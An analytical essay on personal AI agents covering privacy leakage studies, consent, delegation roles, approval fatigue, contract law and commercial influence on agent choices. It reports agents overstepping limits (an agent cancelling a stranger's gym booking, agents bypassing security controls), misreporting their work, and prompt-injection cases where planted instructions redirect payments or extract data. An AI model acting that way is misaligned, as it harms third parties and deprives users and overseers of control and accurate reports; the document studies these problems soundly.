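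Agents were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. An older study, which the Rochester Institute of Technology describes in *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, found that agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse to handle Social Security numbers through third-party tools. One would expect the difference in leak rates from software that has learned which kinds of data are secret but not which settings they belong to. Such an agent would probably protect the woman's card number but reveal her wish to stay in a different hotel from her mother.

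None of these rates measures how likely an agent is to leak personal information when handling an ordinary request. Goel and Gurevych used a program to search for scenarios in which other models leaked, and they warn against reading their figures as estimates of risk in real use. Guo and colleagues rewrote their instructions to make oversharing more likely, for instance by asking for a briefing that the reader could follow without other documents. They then kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. Comparisons between agents are more reliable than the rates themselves, because all the agents were given the same tasks.

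The way *AgentCIScope* decided what was private is also debatable. A language model played three people with different attitudes to privacy, from strict to relaxed, and an item counted as protected only if all three objected to its disclosure. A model then checked the case against the text of a privacy law or other policy. Guo and colleagues report that human reviewers largely agreed with the results. Still, all three judgments came from one model rather than from three people, and the method deliberately leaves out the cases on which people would differ, which may be a large part of family life.

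### An experiment on personalisation

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how people feel about an agent that knows a great deal about them, which leakage rates do not show. In the study, 450 adults in the United States supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat with programs that played either colleagues at a weekly meeting or relatives planning a trip.

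The experiment varied which information the agent could use and when it needed the participant's approval. The agent could use all of the participant's information, only what the participant had not marked as sensitive, or none of it. It needed approval for every message, for no message, or only for messages in which a separate model detected something sensitive. Combining these options made nine versions, with about fifty people in each.

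People whose agent could use all their information were the most worried about privacy and trusted the agent least. Withholding the sensitive items from the agent lowered concern by an estimated 1.39 points on the survey's scale and raised trust by 0.88. Giving it no information at all lowered concern more, by 2.07 points, but raised trust only slightly more, by 0.97. People were about as willing to use an agent that respected their limits as one that knew nothing about them. Personalisation seems to have put them off when it ignored those limits.

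People were less concerned and more trusting when the agent asked for approval only after detecting a risk than when it asked every time. Asking only about risks also weakened the effect of personalisation, so full access to information worried people less. According to the statistical analysis, this was because people felt more in control. Participants who had to approve every message felt less in control, although they actually had more control. Agents that never asked did about as badly on concern and trust as those that always did.

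Zhang and colleagues also claim that asking selectively helped people notice leaks, but the evidence for this is thinner. Among people whose agent had full access, 68% recognised that it had disclosed something they had marked as sensitive, against 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. With about fifty people in each group, the difference between the first two is three people. More strikingly, over a third of all these participants failed to recognise a disclosure of information they had asked to keep private minutes earlier.

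A feeling of control could therefore be misplaced. The detector in the experiment missed about 16% of the messages that contained sensitive information, and someone who relies on it may read unflagged messages less closely. The experiment was also a simulation, so participants did not risk offending real relatives. Even so, the results count against the idea that a company can respect users' privacy simply by asking them more often.

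### What one click can authorise

Companies usually justify such uses of data by pointing out that the user agreed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Health data is under stricter rules, and a company that relies on consent to use it generally needs that consent to be explicit. A company may also process data without consent if it needs the data to perform a contract with the user, but this rule does not specify how much of an inbox an agent needs to book a room.

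A single approval meets these conditions poorly. When the woman connects her email, she agrees to let the agent read messages that nobody has written yet, for tasks she has not thought of, so her approval is hard to call specific. Robb reviews technology for a living, but he misunderstood what "always allow" covered, so his approval was not well informed. Withdrawing approval does not take back information the agent has already passed on. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still knows his address.

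*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that routine click-to-consent has long defeated data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect, use and share only the personal information they need. Once people have clicked, the company can claim permission for nearly everything. The paper presents agents as an opportunity to do better, because an agent works on a particular task, which gives some measure of what information is necessary. The difficulties it lists are working out what data a request in ordinary language requires, keeping irrelevant information out of the model's reasoning, and limiting the agent's access before anyone knows exactly what it will need.

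A better form of consent might cover kinds of information flow instead of accounts. The woman could agree that hotels may have her name and dates, that relatives may know when she arrives, and that nothing from the clinic goes to anybody unless she says so. Each rule specifies a recipient, a type of information and conditions, so it is much closer to how people think about privacy than a switch labelled "email". She would still have to foresee the cases that matter. Robb might well have agreed that buyers may have his address, and forgotten to add that he must be told before they come.

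The GDPR does not apply to people acting in a purely personal or household capacity, so the woman probably breaks no data protection law by letting an agent read her family's messages. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the agent, which needs some legal ground for processing what her sister wrote. The woman cannot give consent on her sister's behalf by clicking to accept a rule.

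People have always shown letters to others, and a woman who writes to her brother, an executive, knows that his secretary may open the envelope. She could reasonably accept that and still object to an agent reading her letter, because an agent can go through letters far more easily than a secretary can, and a company may keep what the agent finds. It would be considerate to tell her about the agent, but few users are likely to notify everyone who has ever written to them.

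### Agents that refuse and negotiate

The same abilities could protect people's privacy. An agent does not get tired of forms, so it could leave every optional field empty, give a hotel a temporary email address and ask why a website wants a date of birth. It could also read the privacy policies that few people finish. Muse might have offered Robb's buyer a pickup at a café. If people usually hand over whatever a web form asks for, an agent that withholds unnecessary details could leave its user with more privacy than she would have managed by herself.

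Some evidence suggests that agents can be made to leak less personal information. Goel and Gurevych gave three models an extra instruction to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing anything. Average leakage on the requests the models attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of outputs that included all the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%, so the drop in leakage did not come from models refusing to do the task. A separate program deleted items that looked sensitive from finished messages, without taking into account what each message was for. This also reduced leakage, but it removed so much that only 22.5% of the outputs remained complete.

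Other work finds a conflict between protecting privacy and completing tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that agents that do better at their tasks tend to commit more privacy violations. In *GapLeak* (2026), agents encountered websites that requested information the user had not authorised them to use. The agents searched other sources for it to finish the task, and manipulated instructions on the website led them to hand over what they had gathered. Telling the agents to use only authorised information partly helped but lowered their success rate.

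The two results are probably compatible. Goel and Gurevych's agents had everything the task required and only had to choose what to leave out, so thinking about the recipient made them better at both completing the task and withholding information. In *GapLeak*, the agent could finish the form only by taking information it should have left alone. Users most need an agent to refuse in that situation, but training it to complete tasks gives it an incentive to proceed. A check immediately before submission worked better, removing most of the unauthorised disclosure without further reducing task success.

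Another approach is to withhold information the agent doesn't need. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design, uses one model to filter the user's data so that the agent dealing with the outside world receives only what the current task requires. If someone asks that agent for anything else, the system checks with the user. The hotel could not then get the agent to reveal the knee operation, because the agent would not have that information. But the filter needs access to all the data, so the woman still has to trust somebody's software with her whole inbox.

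Negotiating is harder for an agent than refusing to share information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that contextual norms and fixed filters do not cover an opponent who deliberately probes for information to use against the user. Suppose the hotel's agent asks whether the woman is coming for a special occasion. If the hotel learns from this friendly question that she is coming for a wedding, it also knows that she cannot change her dates and may pay more for a room. Her agent would have to recognise that this fact, which is usually harmless and hardly secret, has become valuable, and then decline to share it without sounding as though it had something to hide.

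Even a perfectly discreet agent has only as much bargaining power as its user. If a hotel requires a date of birth for a booking, the agent can supply it or look elsewhere, but other hotels may be full on the weekend of a large wedding. Hotels might drop the question if thousands of agents refused to answer it, but an agent that refused alone would usually just lose its user the room.

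## Who decides when an agent acts: instructions, authority and approval

Suppose a woman decides to go to a wedding and asks an agent to book her a hotel. If the hotel's booking form requires her date of birth, somebody has to decide whether to supply it or try another hotel. It is hard to say who, because the agent picked the hotel at her request and she has never seen the form. The question becomes easier if we divide the decision into parts and ask who makes each one.

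### The parts of a decision

Someone has to set a goal, find options, choose the criteria for comparing them, select one and carry it out, and someone has to be able to stop the process. The woman asked her agent to arrange the trip and gave no further instructions, so these tasks were divided between them as follows.

| Part | In the wedding trip | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Going to the wedding | The woman |
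| Finding options | Which hotels and trains come into consideration | The agent, from whatever the booking sites show it |
| Choosing criteria | Price, distance, being near some relatives and away from others | The agent, because she named none |
| Selecting | This hotel, this train | The agent, unless it stops to ask |
| Executing | Paying, answering her sister | The agent |
| Stopping | Cancelling a booking, disconnecting the agent | The woman, if she knows what is happening and the hotel allows it |

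This division works for the train tickets but less well for the criteria, because ranking by price may exclude the inn where her cousins are staying before she selects anything. She could take back that part of the decision by typing "near my cousins, not my mother", but users often don't think of a criterion until they see a result that violates it.

An agent can also set a new goal during another part, such as execution. If it answers the sister's email by agreeing to the speech, it commits the woman to something she never set out to do and to several evenings of writing.

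When an AI agent books a hotel with a woman's card, the record shows the booking as hers. She is the author of the decision if it is also hers in substance. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) provide a test for this in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, adapting an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. On their view, people have meaningful control over a system if its behaviour tracks their reasons and if somebody can trace that behaviour to a person who understands the system and can answer for it. Suppose the woman wanted to stay near her mother. If the agent would have booked the same hotel had she wanted to be far away, the booking does not track her reasons. If a different preference would have changed the result, the booking is largely hers, even if she was asleep when the agent made it.

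Tracing is harder to satisfy because the woman knows her family but cannot predict what the software will do, while its developers can predict what it will do but do not know her family.

### Five roles for the user

Products divide these parts differently. Feng and colleagues name five roles that a developer can give the user, ordered from least to most machine autonomy. The table applies them to the wedding trip.

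| Role | How the trip goes | What the woman still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She plans and searches, and the agent summarises reviews when she asks | Every part |
| Collaborator | They edit a shared plan, and she gives the agent the trains but keeps the hotel | A share of every part, and she can take over any task |
| Consultant | The agent plans, and asks whether she wants to be near her relatives | The goal and much of the criteria; she can pause the agent and request changes |
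| Approver | The agent picks a hotel and asks her to confirm before it pays | The goal, a yes or no, and any rules she set beforehand about what needs approval |
| Observer | The agent books everything, and she can read its log | The goal and an emergency off-switch |

The most important change for authorship is the user's move from consultant to approver, because an approver can reject a bad answer but has little say over what the agent was trying to find. The agent might still ask the same number of questions in both cases. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a research report. It might ask a consultant what the report should achieve, but with an approver it picks a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks for confirmation, offering alternatives only if the user says no.

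An observer's control is even cruder, because the off-switch stops everything the agent is doing. The woman could not use it to stop the email to her sister without also stopping the train booking. Feng and colleagues think this level of autonomy usually brings more risk than benefit. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that the user's contributions would introduce errors, but neither exception applies to a family wedding.

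They also point out that an approver may be no safer than an observer if one careless click lets the agent go ahead. A single role seldom fits a whole task. The woman might sensibly be an observer for the seat reservation, an approver for the hotel payment and an operator for the speech.

### Reading an incomplete mandate

No instruction covers everything, so an agent has to work out what its mandate includes. The man in the gym case of August 2026, whom the press calls Andrew, works for an Australian AI firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, he considered booking classes "a chore" and gave the job to OpenClaw. The agent soon told him it had found a way to book classes well beyond the gym's time limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top.

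The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* describes what followed, relying on an ABC News report. To test whether the booking software would let one user cancel another's reservation, the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. The software had no check to prevent this. The agent told Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third. When he told it to undo the change, it replied that it could not restore the other person's place. It apologised and, at his request, drafted an email to tell the software's provider about the flaw.

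Taken literally, Andrew's question covered only finding options. The agent also selected one and carried it out. Calling this a test doesn't change that, because it removed a real person from a real waiting list.

The agent's reading has some merit. People often phrase instructions as questions, and someone who asks "Could you get us a table for eight?" wants the table booked. Andrew had also just heard about one loophole and responded by asking for more help, which could look like approval of loopholes. It is unclear how much he had accepted by then, because Tom's Hardware says the agent had offered him the early bookings, while The Indian Express says it had used the flaw to make one.

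But neither point extends to cancelling a stranger's place. One can interpret an instruction by its wording, its purpose and the limits anybody would take for granted. Andrew wanted to get into a class, and anybody at a gym takes it for granted that other members keep their places. He also could not have authorised the cancellation even if he had wanted to, because a mandate cannot give an agent more authority than the user has, and the place was not his to give up.

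The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber security agency, issued a notice the day after the ABC report. The notice describes an action that achieved the task in an unintended way, that the user had not explicitly approved and that the agent could not reverse (ASD, 2026). In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) writes that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks on "AI genies". A genie grants a wish by means the wisher would never have chosen. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes the agent as "going rogue". The genie comparison is more accurate, since the agent was still pursuing its user's goal.

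One remedy is to write the limits down. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that authority should come from a specific grant that the user can revoke, not from merely using a product or accepting its general terms. The grant should have clear boundaries, such as a spending limit, a list of permitted kinds of decision, or situations in which the agent needs fresh permission. A spending limit would not have helped the person on the waiting list, because their removal cost nothing. A ban on altering other people's bookings would have helped, but hardly anyone would think to set one before asking an agent to book a gym class.

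Kuilman and colleagues find the same difficulty in a more general form. They say meaningful control requires an explicit account of what a system must and must not do within its area of use. For an assistant that may do almost anything, nobody has settled how large that area is or who should define it. A practical compromise is a broad rule that the agent must ask before doing anything that affects another person or that it cannot undo. Under this rule, the agent would have asked before the gym cancellation if it had recognised its test as such an action.

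### When an agent should ask

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little work. In a 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz treated the choice between acting and asking as a calculation. His example was LookOut, a program that read an email and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling a meeting. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) summarises the idea by saying that an agent should compare the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from deferring to the user.

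A simplified version needs four quantities.

- p is the chance that the user wants the action.
- L is the loss if she does not.
- r is the share of unwanted actions that she catches when the agent asks.
- c is the cost of asking, mainly her time and attention.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the average loss is (1 − p)L. Asking prevents a share r of that loss, so it pays when

r(1 − p)L > c.

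Suppose the agent is about to book a non-refundable room. It is 95% sure that the woman wants it, a mistake would cost her $40, and answering a question takes effort she values at 50 cents. The average loss from going ahead is 0.05 × $40, or $2. If she catches every mistake, r is 1 and asking saves the full $2, so the agent should ask. But asking saves only 40 cents if she catches one mistake in five (r = 0.2), so in that case the agent should not ask. Asking is worthwhile only if she catches at least a quarter of the mistakes.

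The booking is equally risky in both cases, but asking for approval is less useful when the reviewer is careless. If a company's approval screen is so confusing that users miss most mistakes, applying the rule mechanically excuses the company from asking for approval. A better response is to redesign the screen, which raises r, or to reduce L by holding a refundable room until the evening.

Small risks also add up. If a trip takes 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of going as the user wants, the whole trip will go as the user wants only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). In practice the steps are not independent. An agent that misreads the wedding date will book the train, the hotel and the restaurant for the wrong day. Because errors cluster in this way, more than 36% of trips will be flawless, but the trips that go wrong will have more errors.

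### What the rule leaves out

The calculation counts only what happens if the agent does something unwanted. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the woman will agree to give the speech, because she always agrees to what her sister asks. With L still at $40, asking saves 40 cents on average, even if she catches every mistake, and costs 50 cents. So by this calculation the agent should accept on her behalf. But she may want to make this decision herself, even if she would say yes.

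Making L larger does not solve the problem, because L matters only when the agent predicts her answer wrongly, and here it may have predicted correctly. The value of deciding for oneself needs its own term, v, so that the agent asks when r(1 − p)L + v exceeds c. This term does not shrink as the agent's predictions improve. It is large for the speech but may be negative for the seat reservation, because she would rather not think about it.

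No agent can measure v reliably, so the formula mainly shows why better prediction cannot settle every question about when to ask. It does not determine which decisions deserve a high v.

The rule also leaves out other people's losses unless someone adds them. Andrew lost nothing when the agent cancelled a stranger's place, so an agent that counted only his losses had no reason to stop. The agent also estimates p itself, so an overconfident agent will ask too rarely, and least often when it is badly mistaken.

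### Approval fatigue

The rule treats each request separately, but requests affect one another. A user who gets too many may stop reading them, so each extra request lowers r for the next one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why approval fatigue is so hard to avoid. A user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. For each approval request, she has to remember what the agent has done, understand what it is about to do and think of what might go wrong, and current interfaces give her little help. People make routine choices quickly, by rule of thumb, and do not easily switch to careful thought in the middle of a task. She is therefore likely to approve an important request as quickly as the thirty trivial ones before it.

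That position paper reports no experiment of its own. It draws on research into automation in other fields and on programmers' accounts of supervising coding agents, and programmers may face far more approval requests than someone booking a trip. But companies that make agents report the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users who get used to the prompts start approving actions without scrutiny. The companies' view carries weight because they see how people use their products. But they also have an interest in saying that prompts don't work, since this helps them justify agents that request approval less often.

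A high approval rate in developers' data does not prove that users have stopped reading requests. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a user who studies every request should approve 95% of them. A better measure is how many of the unwanted 5% she approves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, called canaries, among an agent's requests and counting how many the user catches, which would give a direct estimate of r. They also suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They admit that both methods are a form of workplace surveillance. At home, a user might reasonably object to an agent that added false bookings to her trip to test her attention.

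Careless approvals may also affect later versions of an agent. If a company treats approval as success when training its models, it rewards whatever tired users accept most readily, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficult parts. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but do not claim to have observed it. Outsiders could also exploit users' fatigue. The Singapore Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear users down or to show them a harmless summary of a harmful action.

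Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that search engine users judge a list of results, while people supervising an agent have to follow a plan as the agent carries it out. That difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot learn. Users might well learn which few requests deserve attention if the agent made those requests look different from the rest.

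Several of the paper's proposals would make requests fewer or more useful. An agent could finish related actions and present them together, so that the woman sees the train, the hotel and the dinner on one page and notices that they are on the wrong weekend. It could offer alternatives instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. It could also ask for her view before giving its own. If she says "near my cousins" before she sees any hotels, she has chosen a criterion, which makes the decision more her own than confirming a booking at the end would. However, early evidence suggests that people may like such systems less, even when the systems reduce overreliance.

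### Which actions users want to approve

Pochampally and colleagues studied what people want when an agent acts for them. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated it on scales from 1 to 5. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent before. The tasks used invented files and a test email account.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
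|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students were concerned that the agent sent the email without showing it first. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

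High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. Submitting the wrong file could hurt a student's grade, but the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others. They acknowledge that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

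The paper calls the students' reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the job well. The ratings only partly support this. The email also had the lowest score for success, so some of the discomfort may have been about the email itself. The evidence is clearer for the schedule, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, although they generally thought the schedule was good.

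The study measured what people want at first contact, so it cannot show whether they would read the fortieth email as carefully as the first. It does suggest where to use a limited number of requests, and its results are consistent with the earlier experiment on group chats, in which people trusted an agent more when it asked only after detecting a risk. Pochampally and colleagues propose setting permissions by type of action, so that an agent always asks before sending an email, never asks before searching files, and asks once before saving a file. They warn that users may allow everything if the settings become too detailed.

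### Failures that approval does not catch

Approval is useful only if the agent then does what the user approved. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 such posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 types.

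In 11.5% of the reported failures, the agent departed from an expected or agreed course of action, such as an approved plan. In another 10.3%, it misreported what it had done, for example by claiming to have updated a file that it had left unchanged. A user who reviews both the plan and the agent's report may therefore still not know what the agent did.

In the posts, users also complained in 276 cases that an agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 81 that it had asked unnecessarily. These counts reflect what people chose to report, so they do not show how often agents make either mistake. People are more likely to write about a deleted folder than about a tedious prompt, and the communities consist largely of programmers.

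Mittal and colleagues showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users to learn which failures they had encountered. Each user rated five of the 23 types of failure. Participants expected more severe failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the types. They rated bypassing a security control, acting without asking and giving excessive powers to other agents as both severe and hard to notice. Unnecessary questions were among the mildest failures, with an average severity of 1.93 out of 5.

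These ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each failure type. Nobody tested whether participants could spot the failures, and people may assume that whatever happens out of sight is serious. Still, the pattern is a concern for any arrangement that relies mainly on the user to notice problems. Only five of 17 participants said that an agent had bypassed a security control while working for them. Such failures may be rare, or the other twelve participants may never have found out about them.

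People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined one, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that most failures are fixable. They were also more likely to rewrite their instructions or check the work themselves. People who had only imagined a failure tended to think of restricting the agent's permissions, which is the only one of these remedies that would still work while the user was asleep.

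### Authority to make contracts

When an agent books a room, it makes a contract, and the law has to determine whether the user must honour it. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) sets out the position in European law. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be a party to the contract or be sued. Its acceptance binds the user if the agent acted within a mandate that the seller can rely on, and if the seller followed the rules for online contracts, which include letting the buyer check and correct the order.

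If the agent exceeds its mandate, the other side generally cannot enforce the contract against the user, and any claim is instead against the company that provided the tool. The main exception is apparent authority, which applies when the user's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the agent was authorised. Suppose the woman told her agent to spend no more than $200 a night and it booked a $600 suite. The hotel saw her name, a valid card and no sign of a limit. It could argue that she had given the agent apparent authority by connecting the card, and her instruction in a private chat would do little to protect her. Her position would be much stronger if the hotel had known about the limit.

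Rida describes the software as a technical means of expressing a person's will, but also applies statutory rules for human representatives. If the agent is only a means, like an automatic ordering system, the woman has accepted the suite herself and would have to argue that she made a mistake. But if it is more like a representative, she can argue that it lacked authority. American law tends to treat the agent as a means. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

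A limit protects the user best when the seller can see it. The EU's revised digital identity law (eIDAS 2) provides for an electronic wallet that can hold proof of an agent's authority. In Rida's example, the proof authorises X to buy goods worth up to €100 on behalf of Y, and a seller's website could check it before accepting the order. The system is being introduced gradually and depends on further technical rules. It suits limits that fit in a few fields, such as an amount or an expiry date. If the agent booked a hotel that the woman dislikes for less than the limit, the booking would still bind her.

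Contract law offers even less help to the person Andrew's agent removed from the waiting list, because that person had no agreement with Andrew or his agent.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override, reverse or disregard it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

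The article covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in certain regulated products and AI for purposes that the Act lists, in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. Booking a hotel is not a listed purpose. Job applications were one of the more common commitments that Comet users delegated, but an agent that fills in the form for an applicant is generally not high-risk, while software that an employer uses to filter applications is.

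These duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will not require an approval step for an ordinary personal agent, so whether the woman gets one depends largely on the company that makes her agent.

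## How developers and platforms influence an agent's choices

The company that makes the woman's agent decides whether it stops for her approval, and also influences which hotel it chooses. She asked for a hotel without naming any criteria, and the agent has no stake in where she sleeps. Its criteria therefore depend on the firm that trained it, the booking sites it reads and perhaps a hotel that pays to be listed near the top.

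Kuilman and colleagues ask whether the result would change if the user's reasons changed, and the same question applies to other people's reasons. Suppose the woman's wishes stay the same, but the Grand Hotel stops paying commission and the agent no longer recommends it. The recommendation depended on the commission. The hotel and the developer who took the payment had taken over that part of the decision, while the agent gained nothing.

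### Where firms can influence a choice

Influence that comes from training is the hardest for users to detect. Developers reward a model for some answers over others, and it learns to produce the kind they rewarded. If they reward answers that people rate highly after a quick look, the agent may learn to confidently recommend one well-known hotel when three are about equally good. This can happen even if nobody at the company cares which hotel the agent recommends, and users can't turn it off in the settings.

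Default settings are easier to see, but most people leave them alone. These defaults determine how many hotels the agent shows, which site it searches first and what it remembers. Changing a setting gives users control only if the company honours the change. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports users' so far unproven allegation that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they switched off its access to their browsing history. Such addresses can contain search terms or account numbers.

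Sellers can also influence how an agent ranks its options. The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, notes that agencies that used to help websites rise in search results now also sell appearances in ChatGPT's answers. He argues that the more decisions depend on the same criteria, the greater the incentive to exploit them. For example, a hotel that learns what a popular model tends to choose can rewrite one web page and reach everybody who uses that model.

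Commercial agreements can narrow a person's choices even when the agent compares options fairly. If the developer has a deal with one booking company and the agent searches only that company's rooms, it may still pick the best of them. Rida warns that agents can limit people through such closed pathways and through dependence on a single interface.

Websites decide which agents to let in. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse on 20 September 2026. Customers saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed the personalised parts of its pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, and had declined to remove Amazon from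 the product. Someone who shops through an agent compares only the shops that admit it. Unless the agent mentions the missing shops, she will probably assume its list covers the whole market.

Commercial influence on people's choices existed before agents. Booking sites also rank hotels partly based on payment, and an agent that reads four of them could reduce the influence of each. Perplexity makes a similar claim about Amazon, saying in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that Amazon dislikes agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Whether the user benefits depends on what does influence the agent, which researchers can test.

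### What agents buy in controlled tests

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents shop in a mock online store. They randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings, reviews and labels to find out which of these affected the agents' choices. Every model favoured the top row of the page, though different models favoured different columns. The agents avoided products with a "sponsored" tag and preferred those that the platform endorsed. Like people, they favoured lower prices and higher ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied widely between models.

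The result for sponsored products is good news for users because it suggests that agents discount advertisements they recognise. But the platform also assigns endorsements and decides which products appear in the top row. A booking site that wanted agents to book a particular room could remove the "sponsored" tag and move the room up the page.

Sellers can also influence an agent's choices. In the same research, a seller's agent made small changes to product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, and in some cases this substantially increased the product's market share.

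Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when search worked ideally. Results worsened sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal, which made a quick reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as better quality. In such a market, a family inn that answers messages in the evening would do badly against a chain that replies at once.

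Some businesses in the simulation also cheated by planting instructions for the customer's agent in their messages. Agents running on GPT-4o then sent all the payments to those businesses, while agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. The developer's choice of model therefore determined whether the attacks worked, and a customer would have had no reason to expect the difference.

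Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so the effects may now be larger or smaller. The tests show what can influence an agent, but they did not measure how often real firms exploit this. People also favour the top of a list, and few would say this ends their autonomy. But a model's bias is much more valuable to a seller than people's varied habits because it recurs for everyone who uses the model.

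### Four ways to influence a hotel booking

Influence can be harmless, as when the woman's cousin tells her that the inn serves a good breakfast. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of influence, and an agent could use any of them to get her to stay at that inn.

| Kind of influence | Meaning | How the agent might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Giving someone reasons that she can weigh | It says the inn is five minutes from the church and her cousins are staying there |
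| Nudging | Changing how options appear without removing any | It selects the inn in advance and leaves the other hotels one click away |
| Manipulation | Bypassing or exploiting someone's reasoning, usually without her noticing | It says only one room is left, when there are twelve |
| Paternalism | Steering or overriding someone's choice for her own good, as somebody else sees it | It hides a hotel with a late bar because her messages suggest she sleeps badly |

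These kinds of influence overlap. Preselecting the inn is a nudge, and it is also paternalistic if the developer does it because guests sleep better there. It comes close to manipulation if the developer does it because the inn pays commission and tired users rarely change the selection.

All the definitions are contested, and Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) decline to settle them in *SHAPE*. They treat influence as acceptable unless it has a property that makes it wrong, and they group the possible properties under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. Exogeneity means that the influence serves somebody else's interests instead of those of the person influenced.

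Their list applies well to a recommendation that earns a hidden commission. The recommendation involves secrecy, because the woman does not know why she is seeing the Grand Hotel, and it serves the developer's interests. If the agent also removed cheaper hotels, it reduced her agency. If it used the clinic's letter to work out that she would pay extra for a lift, it violated her privacy. These problems could exist even if she enjoyed her stay and paid a fair price, so the absence of harm does not excuse the developer. Disclosing the commission would remove the secrecy and let her give the advice less weight, but the conflict of interest would remain.

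The list gives grounds for suspicion but is not enough to decide a case. Bezou-Vrakatseli and her co-authors point out that surgeons harm patients in order to heal them, and that people who follow a recipe accept less agency because the recipe helps them cook.

Nudging changes most when an agent acts alone, because the user may have no chance to opt out. Defenders of nudging say that it leaves people free because they can refuse the default, as an employee can leave a pension plan in which the employer enrolled them. If an agent books the developer's preselected inn while the user is asleep, the default becomes a booking before the user can refuse it, and "nudge" understates the developer's influence.

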